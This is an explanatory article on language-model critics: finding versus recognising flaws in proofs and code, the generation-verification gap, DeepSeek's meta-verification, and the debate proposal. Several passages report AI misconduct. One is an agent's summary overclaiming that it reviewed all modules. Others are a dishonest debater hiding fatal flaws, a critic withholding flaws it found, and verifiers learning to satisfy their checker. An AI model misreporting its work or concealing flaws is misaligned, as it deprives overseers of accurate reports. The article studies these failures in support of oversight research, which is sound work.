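# Finding flaws and recognising them: two abilities of language-model critics

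## What a critic does when it judges a flaw and when it looks for one

A critic is a language model asked to find or judge flaws in a piece of work, or artifact. The artifact may be a mathematical proof, a research paper, a computer program or an argument in prose. Software teams use critics to review code changes before merging them, and AI researchers use critics to grade proofs and check other models' written reasoning.

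"Criticism" covers two different tasks, and a critic can do well at one and badly at the other. In *recognition*, the critic receives an artifact and a claimed flaw, such as a proof and the claim that step 17 divides by a quantity that might be zero, and judges whether the flaw is real. In *search*, the critic receives only the artifact and returns a list of flaws, which may be empty. *Exhaustive search* aims to find every flaw, so the critic needs a reason to stop other than having found one.

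Many published tests of error-finding do not require the critic to find every error. In *FaithSieve* (2026), which uses formal verification to check proofs in ordinary mathematical language, the input is a problem and a proof of *n* steps. The output is either "correct" or the number of the first erroneous step, and any later errors are ignored. The convention of stopping at the first error arose because a later step can follow validly from an earlier mistake, and it is then unclear whether to call that step wrong. For this reason, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues had annotators skip everything after the first wrong step when they built the dataset for *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023).

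A prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) turns the same convention into an instruction to read from the beginning and stop at the first bad step. This is enough for grading, where one serious error determines the mark, but not for an author who wants to repair the proof. The verifier prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) requires the critic to skip any steps that rely on an error that breaks the logic, but still check independent parts, such as the other cases in a proof by cases.

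### One flaw and no flaws

Part of the difference between recognising a flaw and searching for flaws applies to any critic, not only a language model. Recognition concerns a single instance, and one example is enough to establish that a proof contains a flaw. An exhaustive search ends in the claim that no flaw remains, which covers every place in the artifact and every kind of flaw that could occur there, so no single observation can establish it. The critic makes this claim even if it does not state it, because offering a list as complete implies that nothing else is wrong.

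The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this point about software in *On the reliability of programs*, arguing that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a machine that multiplied 27-bit numbers. It could be given 2^54 different multiplications, and trying each once at 2^14 per second would take about 30,000 years.

The maxim has exceptions. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can try every input if there are few enough, or prove that whole classes of inputs behave alike and test one from each. To show that a proof of 40 steps has no flaw, a critic would have to rule out every kind of error at every step. It can check all 40 steps, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a step can go wrong. For example, a step can be algebraically correct and still apply a theorem whose hypotheses fail,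 or leave out a case. The essay adds that a proof of correctness shows only conformance to a specification. Most papers and arguments have no written specification, so even what "no flaw" means for them is somewhat unclear.

It can still be reasonable to declare something absent on partial evidence. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019), a review of how doctors search images, describes someone looking for a pepper grinder in a kitchen. The person can rightly conclude that it isn't there without checking the floor, because pepper grinders are never on the floor. Similarly, a critic's empty list can be good evidence that there are no flaws, if the critic looked where flaws tend to be and would have noticed them there.

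### What a hint supplies

A critic can be given only the artifact, a full statement of the flaw, or some amount of help in between. It is useful to distinguish five hint levels.

| Hint level | Example | Place to look | Hypothesis to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Review this proof." | No | No |
| A flaw exists | "This proof contains an error." | No | No |
| Type | "A case is missing." | No | In part |
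| Location | "Look at step 17." | Yes | No |
| The flaw itself | "Step 17 divides by *x*, which may be zero." | Yes | Yes |

Pointing out a flaw therefore gives the critic both a place to look and a hypothesis to test. Saying only that a flaw exists gives it neither, although it rules out an empty list of flaws as an answer.

A hypothesis about what might be wrong can by itself help a model find many more flaws. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues deliberately damaged chains of reasoning about moral questions by deleting a necessary step, inserting a contradiction or inserting an invented detail. When the prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, the judging model caught 31% of the omissions. When the prompt also defined the three types of damage, the model caught 79%, and its rate of false alarms on undamaged chains stayed at 20%. The definitions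 gave the model something to check for without revealing where the damage was or which type was present. A prompt that told the model to look for a missing premise raised detection to 90%, but the model then objected to half of the undamaged chains, so a hypothesis can also lead a model to agree that there is a flaw when there is none.

Telling a critic where to look seems to help less when it has no hypothesis about what is wrong. In 2023, Tyen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could name the first mistake in a chain of reasoning, or correctly say that there was none. It was right in 39.8% of cases when it saw the whole chain and had to answer at once, and in 52.87% when they asked about each step in turn. So even when the researchers directed GPT-4 to every step, nearly half of its answers were wrong. Some of these errors were false alarms on sound steps rather than missed mistakes, and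 GPT-4 is now a very old model.

Location hints also vary in how precise they are. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compared marking suspect words with marking whole paragraphs. The model that received the hints repaired 11.4% of wrong solutions at the first attempt with word marks and 8.9% with paragraph marks. Other kinds of help fall outside the five levels. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gave models the correct reference solution alongside a student's faulty one, and the models still struggled to find the student's first wrong step.

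### Looking at a flaw without noticing it

Between recognition and search, then, there is a middle ability: noticing a flaw while looking straight at it, when nobody has said what is wrong. Radiology has a long history of trying to measure this in people. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine recorded the eye movements of radiologists who were searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, and sorted the missed nodules by what the eyes had done. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives the rule. If the gaze never landed near the nodule, the miss was a search error. If it landed within 2.8 degrees for less than 600 milliseconds, it was a recognition error, and if it stayed longer, a decision error, on the theory that the radiologist had seen something and dismissed it. The shares were about 30%, 25% and 45%. (A "recognition error" in this literature is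 a failure to notice, which is not the same as misjudging a flaw that someone else has pointed out.)

On these figures, the radiologist had looked at roughly 70% of the missed nodules. Wu and Wolfe describe a more striking case, in which researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into a lung scan and 20 of 24 radiologists failed to notice it, even though their eyes rested on it for about a third of a second on average. The gorilla was easy to detect in control conditions. The radiologists looked in the right place but with the wrong hypothesis, because they were searching for small white nodules.

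The exact split between noticing and deciding is somewhat doubtful. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* criticises it for relying on a single cut-off in viewing time, when different abnormalities take different times to recognise. The distinction between looking and not looking is more reliable.

Critics that work as agents, opening files and running commands themselves, leave a similar record. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a code review in which the agent never opened 85 of 221 modules and flagged two of the four defects the researchers had planted. The agent's summary said it had "enumerated and compiled" all 221, which was true but rather misleading.

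In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), the agents had little trouble finding the relevant file, because the list of changed lines almost always included it. In 68% of the misses that the researchers scanned, the agent had reported something in the right file, but the judge ruled that it described a different mechanism. For example, one change to the program curl left a pointer to memory that had already been released. All eight agents reported on the file, but four of them described a memory leak, which is a different bug. The researchers did not re-examine the rejected reports, so some of the reports in the 68% may have described other real bugs.

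Both kinds of failure appear in *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), where agents look for bugs in a piece of software by using it. Averaged over 14 agents, 75.4% of attempts identified the right feature and 40.8% got through all five stages to a working fix. Some of that drop comes from failures to repair bugs rather than to find them. But in one task, an agent reproduced a failed merge of two author records and then blamed the wrong cause.

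### A simple model of recall

*Recall* is the share of the real flaws that the critic reports. An illustrative model breaks it into three factors:

recall = P(inspected) × P(noticed if inspected) × P(reported if noticed)

This breakdown is hard to dispute, as long as a critic cannot report a flaw it has not noticed or notice one it has not inspected. But the factors are hard to measure. Inspection is clear-cut when an agent has to open a file to read it. When a whole proof fits into one prompt, however, the model processes every word, so "inspecting" a step has to mean something like checking it. Researchers can observe that only in part, from the reasoning the model writes down. In a test on financial documents, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that models had most trouble with errors in the middle of a document, and suggested that this is because they revisit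 the middle less often. That would be a failure of inspection, but poorer noticing could produce the same result.

For example, a 40-step proof has three flaws at random places. A critic checks 25 of the steps, notices 60% of the flaws in them, and reports every flaw it notices. Its recall is 25/40 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.375, so it finds about 1.1 of the three flaws on average. If the same critic would confirm 90% of real flaws shown to it, that rate would not enter the recall calculation. The critic would score 90% on a recognition test and 37.5% on a search test, and both scores would be correct. The difference resembles the generation-verification gap, the amount by which a model is better at checking candidate outputs than at producing good ones.

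Checking all 40 steps would raise this critic's recall to 0.6. Raising its noticing rate to 90% while still checking only 25 steps would give a recall of about 0.56. The critic would need both changes to find as large a share of the flaws as it can confirm.

The example also shows that a critic's verdict on a whole proof can be a poor measure of how well it searches for flaws. If the critic notices each inspected flaw independently of the others, it has about a 76% chance of finding at least one of the three, but only about a 5% chance of finding them all. It would therefore grade flawed proofs fairly well but rarely list every flaw.

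Real critics need not choose their steps at random. Wu and Wolfe cite a study in which radiologists searched on average only 26% of the lung tissue in a scan, yet covered 75% of the nodules. A critic that chose its steps equally well would check about ten of the 40 and reach a recall of 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, which is higher than it would get by checking 25 steps at random. A critic's *search policy* is the set of learned tendencies that determine where it looks next, what it checks there and when it stops.

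### The cost of reporting too much

A critic could reach perfect recall by objecting to everything, so it should also be judged on *precision*, the share of its reported flaws that are real. A reported flaw that isn't real is called a *false positive*.

Two small models in the financial-documents test had the same recall, 24.67%, but one had a precision of 13.65% and the other 54.41%. For every 100 real errors, each would find about 25. A reader would have to separate these from about 156 false positives with the less precise model and about 21 with the other. Recall and precision do not always trade off against each other. The less precise model was Qwen3-8B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and switching the reasoning on raised both its precision, to 39.31%, and its recall, to 38%.

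More checking can also produce more false objections. Tyen and colleagues found that models were considerably less accurate on flawless chains of reasoning when asked to reason about each step separately than when asked one question about the whole chain. They suggested that each extra call gives the model another chance to report a mistake. For example, a critic that wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, independently each time, has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.98^40) of objecting somewhere in a flawless 40-step proof.

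Both measures also require deciding whether a reported flaw is the same as a known one. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses GPT 5.5 to summarise each known error in a sentence and then judge the critic's reports against that summary. The instructions tell GPT 5.5 to treat the expert referees' list of errors as complete, so if the referees overlooked a real flaw, reporting it counts as a false positive and missing it carries no penalty. This way of testing whether a critic finds every flaw therefore requires people to have found them all first. Planting defects avoids part of the problem, since the researchers know what they put in, but the artifact may already have had other flaws.

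### Why a search might be incomplete

Suppose a critic confirms most of the flaws that people show it but misses many of the same flaws when it searches for them. It may be unable to notice such flaws without a hypothesis, however carefully it looks. It may instead have learned a poor policy, so that it could have noticed the flaws but training left it with a habit of skipping that sort of step or stopping early. Or it may lack motivation, so that it could search thoroughly but, in some sense that needs spelling out, does not try to. If the critic misses many flaws in steps it has really checked, that would point towards a lack of ability. If it leaves many steps unchecked, that fits a learned policy and a lack of motivation about equally well, and recall figures alone cannot separate the two.

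## The generation-verification gap applied to criticism itself

In many methods for training language models on their own outputs, a model checks its answers and then learns from the ones it judged to be good. These methods depend on the generation-verification gap. Writing a good list of the flaws in a proof is itself a generation task, even though criticism looks like verification and one might therefore expect critics to benefit from the gap.

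### How researchers measure the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the gap as the improvement that comes from filtering a model's answers through a checker, which may be another model or the same one:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here *f* is the model that writes the answers, *g* is the model that checks them, and *J* is the average quality of the answers over a task's problems. The checker gives each answer *y* to a problem *x* a score û_g(x, y), and the function *w* turns that score into a weight. The expression f[w(û_g)] is the reweighted distribution of answers, in which each answer's probability is proportional to f(y | x) · w(û_g(x, y)). In most of the experiments, the weight was 1 for answers that reached a threshold score and 0 for the rest, which were therefore discarded.

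Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts, and the checker keeps 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 40 right ones and 20 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 50% to about 67%, so the gap is about 17 percentage points. The *relative gap* divides the gain on each problem by the largest gain possible on that problem, then averages over problems. In this example it is about 17 out of a possible 50 points, or one third.

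This definition is stricter than asking whether a model scores higher on checking than on solving. If a model solves only 10% of problems, a checker that marks every answer as wrong will be right 90% of the time, but it won't help anyone pick out a correct answer.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each problem and had a model judge each answer once. Depending on the method, the judgement was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", a score with a short justification, or the result of a knockout tournament between answers. The models were mostly base models, which are not trained as assistants, and all are now old.

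On mathematics problems, when the models gave scores with justifications, the relative gap generally grew with pretraining compute. In the Qwen-1.5 family it rose from about zero for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 15% for the largest (72 billion), with one dip in between. The absolute gap showed no clear trend. When the researchers paired different models, a stronger checker widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, which they attributed to stronger models making errors that are harder to detect. In some chat-tuned models, the relative gap did not grow with pretraining compute, which matters because critics usually have to be tuned to follow instructions.

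### Where the gap is missing

Song and colleagues write that small models had no gap under nearly all methods, giving the smallest Qwen-1.5 model, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B as examples. Their figures clearly support this only for the Qwen-1.5 model. The other two had positive gaps under most methods.

The gap was also close to zero or negative on Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions. The researchers reasoned that a model has either learned a fact or not, so checking adds little.

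The Sudoku results were more surprising, because most models had no gap even on small 4 × 4 puzzles, where checking a completed grid takes only a few comparisons. Qwen-2 72B solved the puzzles in 8.8% of attempts and gained 17 points from filtering, but the 7B version gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but very little checked Sudoku. Whatever the reason, a task that is easy to check in principle may not be easy for a particular model to check.

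*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) revised the finding about factual knowledge. The researchers taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and tested during training whether each model could name the answer and whether it could judge a proposed one. The models consistently learned to verify before they could generate, and the gap usually closed with more training. It opened again when the researchers trained the models on unrelated facts, because the models lost the ability to generate the original answers sooner than the ability to verify them. On this account, a factual gap appears when a model has seen a fact often enough to recognise it but not often enough to recall it.

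Commercial models showed a similar pattern. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right about half the time. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. These figures are not directly comparable, because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the scores. But given one correct and one wrong score for the same game, GPT 5.4 would accept the correct one and reject the wrong one about 70% of the time, which is still better than its accuracy when asked for the score.

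Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap on trivia because the models had already seen those facts often enough for the gap to close. This is possible, but no model in Song and colleagues' study answered more than 46% of the questions correctly, so the explanation holds only if the models knew some of the facts thoroughly and others hardly at all, with few in between. The studies also differ in that Davidson and colleagues' models judged answers that someone else proposed, whereas Song and colleagues' models judged their own. A model's own wrong answer is presumably harder to reject, because the model already gave it a fairly high probability.

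Some of the models' advantage in verification over generation may also come from agreeing too readily. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed answer to a factual question, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one.

### A critique is also an output

Now let *x* be a problem and a proposed proof, and let *y* be a critique of that proof. The formal definition applies unchanged. *f* writes critiques, *g* scores them, and the gap is how much the critiques improve after filtering. Finding a flaw counts both as verifying the proof and as generating the critique.

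| Output | Producing it | Checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Solve the problem | Find flaws in the proof |
| Critique | Find flaws in the proof | Judge whether the reported flaws are real |
| Judgement of the critique | Judge whether the reported flaws are real | Find mistakes in the judgement |

The gap between solving a problem and checking a solution can recur within checking, as a gap between finding flaws and judging whether reported flaws are real. A model that checks proofs much better than it writes them may still be much worse at finding flaws than at confirming reported ones.

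Filtering critiques can only help if they vary in quality, which Song and colleagues list as a condition for any improvement. If a proof omits a case and none of 128 critiques mentions it, no filter can add it. Pooling the confirmed flaws from all 128 would often give a longer list than any single critique, but the list still couldn't include a flaw that every critique missed.

Checking whether a critique's claims are correct is much easier than checking whether it has found every flaw. A model can go straight to step 17 to judge the claim that it divides by zero. But to judge whether the critique is complete, the model has to search the whole proof again, which is about as hard as finding the flaws in the first place.

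### How DeepSeek trained a checker for critiques

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, addressed both levels when they trained a model at DeepSeek to write and check proofs. They began with a verifier that read a proof, summarised any flaws and gave it a score. Experts had scored each proof in the training set 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound overall but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The team trained the verifier by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. If an output had the required format, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where *s* is the experts' score and *s′* the verifier's.

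This reward depended on the score, not on the content of the summary. If a proof deserved 0, a verifier that gave it 0 earned the full reward even if it had invented every flaw on its list.

The team's remedy was *meta-verification*, which means checking whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a meta-verifier to predict their ratings. They then multiplied the meta-verifier's rating into the verifier's reward:

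R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score cannot make up for a list of invented flaws. The table applies the formula to a proof that has three fatal flaws and deserves a score of 0, assuming the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| What the verifier does | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports all three flaws, gives 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports one of the flaws, gives 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
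| Reports one real and one invented flaw, gives 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports only invented flaws, gives 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports no flaws, gives 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows earn the same reward, so the verifier has no incentive to keep searching after it finds one fatal flaw. The last row follows from a rule in the meta-verifier's instructions. If an analysis reports no errors, the meta-verifier must accept its treatment of errors as reasonable, even when the proof has obvious ones. Meta-verification therefore measures precision but not recall. A missed flaw lowers the verifier's reward only if it makes the score wrong.

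With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate, so testing only the scores would not have revealed the improvement. The meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the quality ratings, so some of the rise may reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

DeepSeek also needed the verifier to keep up with the model that wrote the proofs. Song and colleagues had found that when a model trains repeatedly on its own filtered answers, the gap falls to nearly zero within two or three rounds. Shao and colleagues tried to keep it open by retraining the verifier on new and harder proofs. Human labelling was too slow for this, so they automated it:

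1. The verifier writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports flaws, the meta-verifier makes *m* assessments. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
3. The proof receives the lowest score that any analysis gave it, as long as at least *k* of the analyses giving that score are valid.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the proof receives a score of 1. In all other cases the team discards the proof or sends it to experts.

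In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels aligned well with expert judgement, but they give no rate of agreement.

The procedure makes up for unreliable search by repeating it. If one analysis has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, at least one of 64 independent analyses will catch it 99.9% of the time. But if the verifier never detects flaws of a certain kind, more analyses don't help, and the procedure labels the proof correct.

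### Is judging a critique easier than writing one?

Shao and colleagues justify their procedure by stating that meta-verification is easier than identifying issues from scratch, and that models need fewer examples to master it. They do not test either claim. To test the first, they could have taken a set of known flaws and compared how often the verifier reported them unprompted with how often it confirmed someone else's reports of them, with false reports mixed in. Testing the second would require comparing the two skills after equal amounts of training.

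The evidence they do give is indirect. The automatic labels were good enough to train a strong system, which they then tested on 24 problems from three mathematics competitions. The proofs that fully solved a problem passed all 64 verification attempts, and for the unsolved problems the model typically identified genuine errors in its own work. This is good evidence that many searches followed by a filter will turn up at least one serious flaw. But the same result could occur if judging and searching were equally hard and most of the success came from repetition.

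The claim is still plausible, because a reported flaw gives the meta-verifier a place to look and a hypothesis to test. But the meta-verifier's task is easier partly because DeepSeek's definition of it does not include looking for flaws the verifier missed.

### Newer measurements of verifiers

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 888 model-written proofs for university-level problems. Experts marked errors throughout each proof instead of stopping at the first, because the first error is often a slip and the one that ruins the proof comes later. The paper scored each verifier twice, once on its verdict alone and once on whether its reasons also matched the experts' analysis.

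GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 70.6% and 55.8%. The benchmark favours proofs that a verifier had judged inconsistently over repeated attempts, so these models would probably do better on a typical proof.

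Kong and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, both to verify proofs and as a meta-verifier to judge other critics. It rejected only 32% of the invalid proofs for reasons that matched the experts', but as a meta-verifier it agreed with expert assessments 96.7% of the time. This difference supports Shao and colleagues' claim less strongly than it appears to, because the meta-verifier was given the experts' analysis and only needed to compare two texts. DeepSeek's meta-verifier had no expert analysis and had to work out from the proof whether a flaw was real.

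Kong and colleagues also used the answer key to penalise missed errors in training. They rewarded one verifier only for correct verdicts and another for correct reasons as well. The first rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs and the second 72.1%. By contrast, DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which ignored missed errors, had left scoring accuracy unchanged. The comparison suggests that penalising missed errors may improve verification, but Kong and colleagues tested their verifiers on only 94 proofs.

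Repetition helped more on the same 94 proofs. After further training, the team ran the verifier eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs accepted it. This raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77% to 85%, and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted only from 81.4% to 79.4%. This supports Shao and colleagues' other premise, that repeated searches catch more real flaws.

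Kong and colleagues also compared 11 models on 31 problems from both the proof-writing and proof-checking tests. Models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more of the invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation between proof writing and the overall verification score was only 0.21, partly because some models that wrote strong proofs also rejected many valid ones.

### Flaws as certificates

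Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea that checking can be easier than finding. In the class of problems called NP, every "yes" answer has a *certificate*, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. A completed grid is a certificate that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some of these problems have no fast method for finding a certificate.

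A criticism that points to a specific flaw works rather like a certificate. For example, a reader can check the short claim "Step 17 divides by *x*, which may be zero" without reading the rest of the proof. The claim that a proof has no flaws usually has no comparable certificate. The main exception is a proof in a formal language such as Lean, which a computer can check completely, but someone first has to write the formal version.

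The comparison with NP fails in two ways. The theory of NP describes how the work grows with problem size, not what a particular model can do with a particular problem. The Sudoku results show this, since most of the models failed to benefit from an easy check. A language model can also misjudge a flaw, whereas a computer can check a certificate reliably.

The comparison can also make searching for flaws look harder than it is. If every flaw in a 40-step proof lies within a single step, a critic can find them all with 40 checks. The number of checks then grows in proportion to the length of the proof, far more slowly than the growth expected for hard NP problems. Flaws that involve several steps are harder to find, because there are 780 pairs of steps that might contradict each other, and a missing case is not located at any step.

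Kong and colleagues suggest that verifiers struggle most with these wider flaws, which require checking the whole argument. Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 74 had reasoning errors and 25 had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument. But their category of reasoning errors includes false claims and calculation mistakes, which a critic can often catch by checking a single step, so the figures only partly support the suggestion.

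### Flaws that nobody can locate

A certificate is useful only if someone can find it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue in front of a human judge. The agents take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Ideally, if one agent argued for a false answer, the other would find the mistake and point it out, so the judge would only have to recognise it.

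In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests of this idea with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* and had no fix for it.

For example, suppose an argument has 100 steps, and an honest debater thinks each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 are right is only about 37% (0.99^100). The debater has good reason to doubt the conclusion, but any step they pick out is 99% likely to be right. They can say only that there is probably an error somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is sound.

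In such a case, a short certificate exists that the judge could check, but neither debater can produce it. The judge's ability to recognise flaws then doesn't help, because nobody proposes the right one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) has since discussed the problem using formal models of debate from complexity theory.

Most proofs are not written to hide their flaws, so an ordinary critic should rarely face anything this difficult. But training can unintentionally favour hidden flaws. DeepSeek rewarded its proof writer based on the verifier's score, so whenever the verifier missed a flaw, training reinforced the flawed proof as if it were sound. Retraining the verifier on harder proofs counteracts this, but only for flaws that at least some of its analyses catch.

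## The gap between telling good work from bad and saying what is wrong

In Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments, an honest debater could tell that an argument was probably wrong but not where the flaw was. Language models can be in the same position. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to measure the discrimination-critique gap, which is how far a model's ability to tell good work from bad exceeds its ability to state what is wrong.

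The OpenAI researchers wanted models to help people judge work that is hard to check unaided. A model that can tell an answer is bad but can't explain why is of little help to a human judge.

### How Saunders and colleagues measured the gap

The researchers fine-tuned five models of different capability, all now very old, mainly to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. They also trained each model to classify summaries as flawed or not and to write critiques of them. Because the same model did all these tasks, they expected that any information about a mistake it could use in one task would also be available in the others.

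They then compared three quantities:

- *G* (generation) is the average quality of a single answer.
- *D* (discrimination) measures what the model's verdicts are worth. The model writes *N* answers and estimates the probability that each contains a flaw. D is the quality of the answer with the lowest estimate.
- *C* (critique) measures what its critiques are worth. The model writes *N* answers and a critique of each. A human judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is. C is the quality of the answer with the least severe valid criticism.

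The discrimination-critique gap is D − C. Comparing answers to the same question has an advantage over counting correct verdicts, because a model can't score well just by recognising which questions are hard.

The main experiments used two answers per question. One measure of quality was how often people preferred the chosen answer to an ordinary one. On that scale G is 50% by definition, and D and C can be at most 1 − 1/(2N), which is 75% for two answers. The gap therefore can't exceed 25 percentage points unless choosing by critique is worse than choosing at random.

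Saunders and colleagues expected D to exceed C in general, because people can often judge correctly without being able to justify the judgement. For example, people can easily tell cats from dogs but struggle to explain why a particular photo of a cat doesn't show a dog. They tested this on summaries and on four artificial tasks in which a program replaced the human judge.

| Task | What a critique had to name | D − C |
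|---|---|---|
| Summarise one aspect of a passage | Any flaw | Positive |
| Find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula (3-SAT) | A clause that the values fail to satisfy | Positive |
| Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Put words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or a neighbouring pair in the wrong order | Negative |
| Answer two multiple-choice questions about a passage (RACE) | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Negative |

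On summaries, larger models gave both better critiques and better verdicts, so the gap stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. The gap may have shrunk with model size on most of the artificial tasks, but it grew on RACE. These trends come from 2022 models that learned only by imitating human demonstrations, so they are weak evidence about whether the gap persists in current models.

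Part of the positive gap came from allowing the model only one critique per answer. When the human judge saw eight critiques of each summary, C rose, but it still seemed to be lower than D.

### Why the gap was sometimes negative

A negative gap seems odd, since a model that can name a flaw should also be able to say that there is one. Saunders and colleagues attributed this to how they defined C. The model had to write a critique even if it thought the answer was perfect, and someone else then checked whether the critique was valid. The model could in effect guess at a flaw and rely on the checker to reject wrong guesses, but it had no such help with D.

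Suppose a model has written one right and one wrong answer to a sum, and its verdicts on them are no better than chance. Choosing by verdict then picks the right answer 50% of the time. Now suppose the model criticises both answers, and a checker rejects any criticism of the right one. If the model correctly names a wrong digit in 40% of wrong answers, the checker picks the right answer in those cases. A coin toss decides the other 60% and is right in half of them. C, the accuracy of choosing by criticism, is therefore 40% + 30% = 70%, and the gap is 50% − 70% = −20 points.

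Such guessing is especially easy on RACE because only two questions could be wrong. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the negative gaps would turn positive if the model had to judge its own critiques, but they did not test this. They also noted that writing a critique may help a model reason about its verdict. This complicates repeating the measurement now, because reasoning models usually write out their checks before giving a verdict, so D already includes some search for flaws.

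Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, found a similar pattern in medical notes. They tested 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters on pairs of notes that differed in one sentence, which contained an error in only one of the notes. The models saw each note separately. Thirteen of them judged both notes of a pair correctly less often than the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. Many flagged both notes as containing errors. In most of those cases, the evidence the model quoted from the faulty note included the faulty sentence.

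Under Saunders and colleagues' method, a human would dismiss the complaint about the error-free note, so such a model could do well on C even if its verdicts were useless. But quoting the right sentence is weak evidence that a model has found the error. In Zhang and Beheshti's example, the sentence names the bacterium that caused the infection, and a model might quote it in any review.

### Being right without giving the reason

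Saunders and colleagues interpreted the positive gap on summaries as a sign that large models have relevant knowledge that they do not put into critiques. This may be true, but a model might correctly judge work as flawed yet give no valid critique for at least three reasons. It may have relied on surface signs without locating any flaw, found the flaw but been unable to describe it, or been able to describe the flaw but withheld it.

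Suppose three critics each judge 100 pairs of proofs, with one sound proof and one flawed proof in each pair. Each critic identifies the sound proof in 90 pairs, and in 40 of those it also writes a valid critique of the flawed proof. A human who chooses by critique gets these 40 pairs right and, by chance, half of the other 60, so C is 70%. All three critics have a gap of 20 points between verdict accuracy and C, but they differ in the 50 pairs where the verdict was right and the critique was not valid.

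| What happened in the 50 pairs | What might help |
|---|---|
| The critic noticed that the flawed proof was carelessly written | Making it check the steps |
| The critic found the flaw but couldn't describe it | Practice in writing critiques, or letting it mark the faulty step |
| The critic found the flaw and withheld it | Removing whatever made withholding pay |

The critic that treats careless writing as a sign of bad work might learn to invent plausible flaws if training pushed it to give more reasons without making it check more steps. In the three-factor model of recall, this critic fails to inspect or notice the flaw, whereas the other two critics fail to report it.

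Saunders and colleagues suggest that a discriminator could rely on surface signs. People wrote some of the summaries, so it might recognise a writer's style and guess that this writer's summaries tend to have flaws. Style can't explain the positive gap on 3-SAT, where an answer is a list of true-or-false values, although those values may contain other clues.

More recent studies confirm that correct verdicts often come with bad reasons, as Kong and colleagues found for proofs. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that 30.3% of models' correct verdicts on program code rested on invented or causally wrong reasoning. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) describes one way this happens. A model given a function without the surrounding program may flag a harmless line, but its verdict of "vulnerable" is still correct if the function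 has a different flaw.

A model that gives a bad reason may still have come close to the flaw. In an example from *VulReaD* (2026), a model correctly called some code vulnerable but classified the weakness as releasing an invalid pointer, when the real problem was that the program never released some memory. Both weaknesses concern the release of memory, so the model may have looked at the right lines and misdescribed what was wrong with them.

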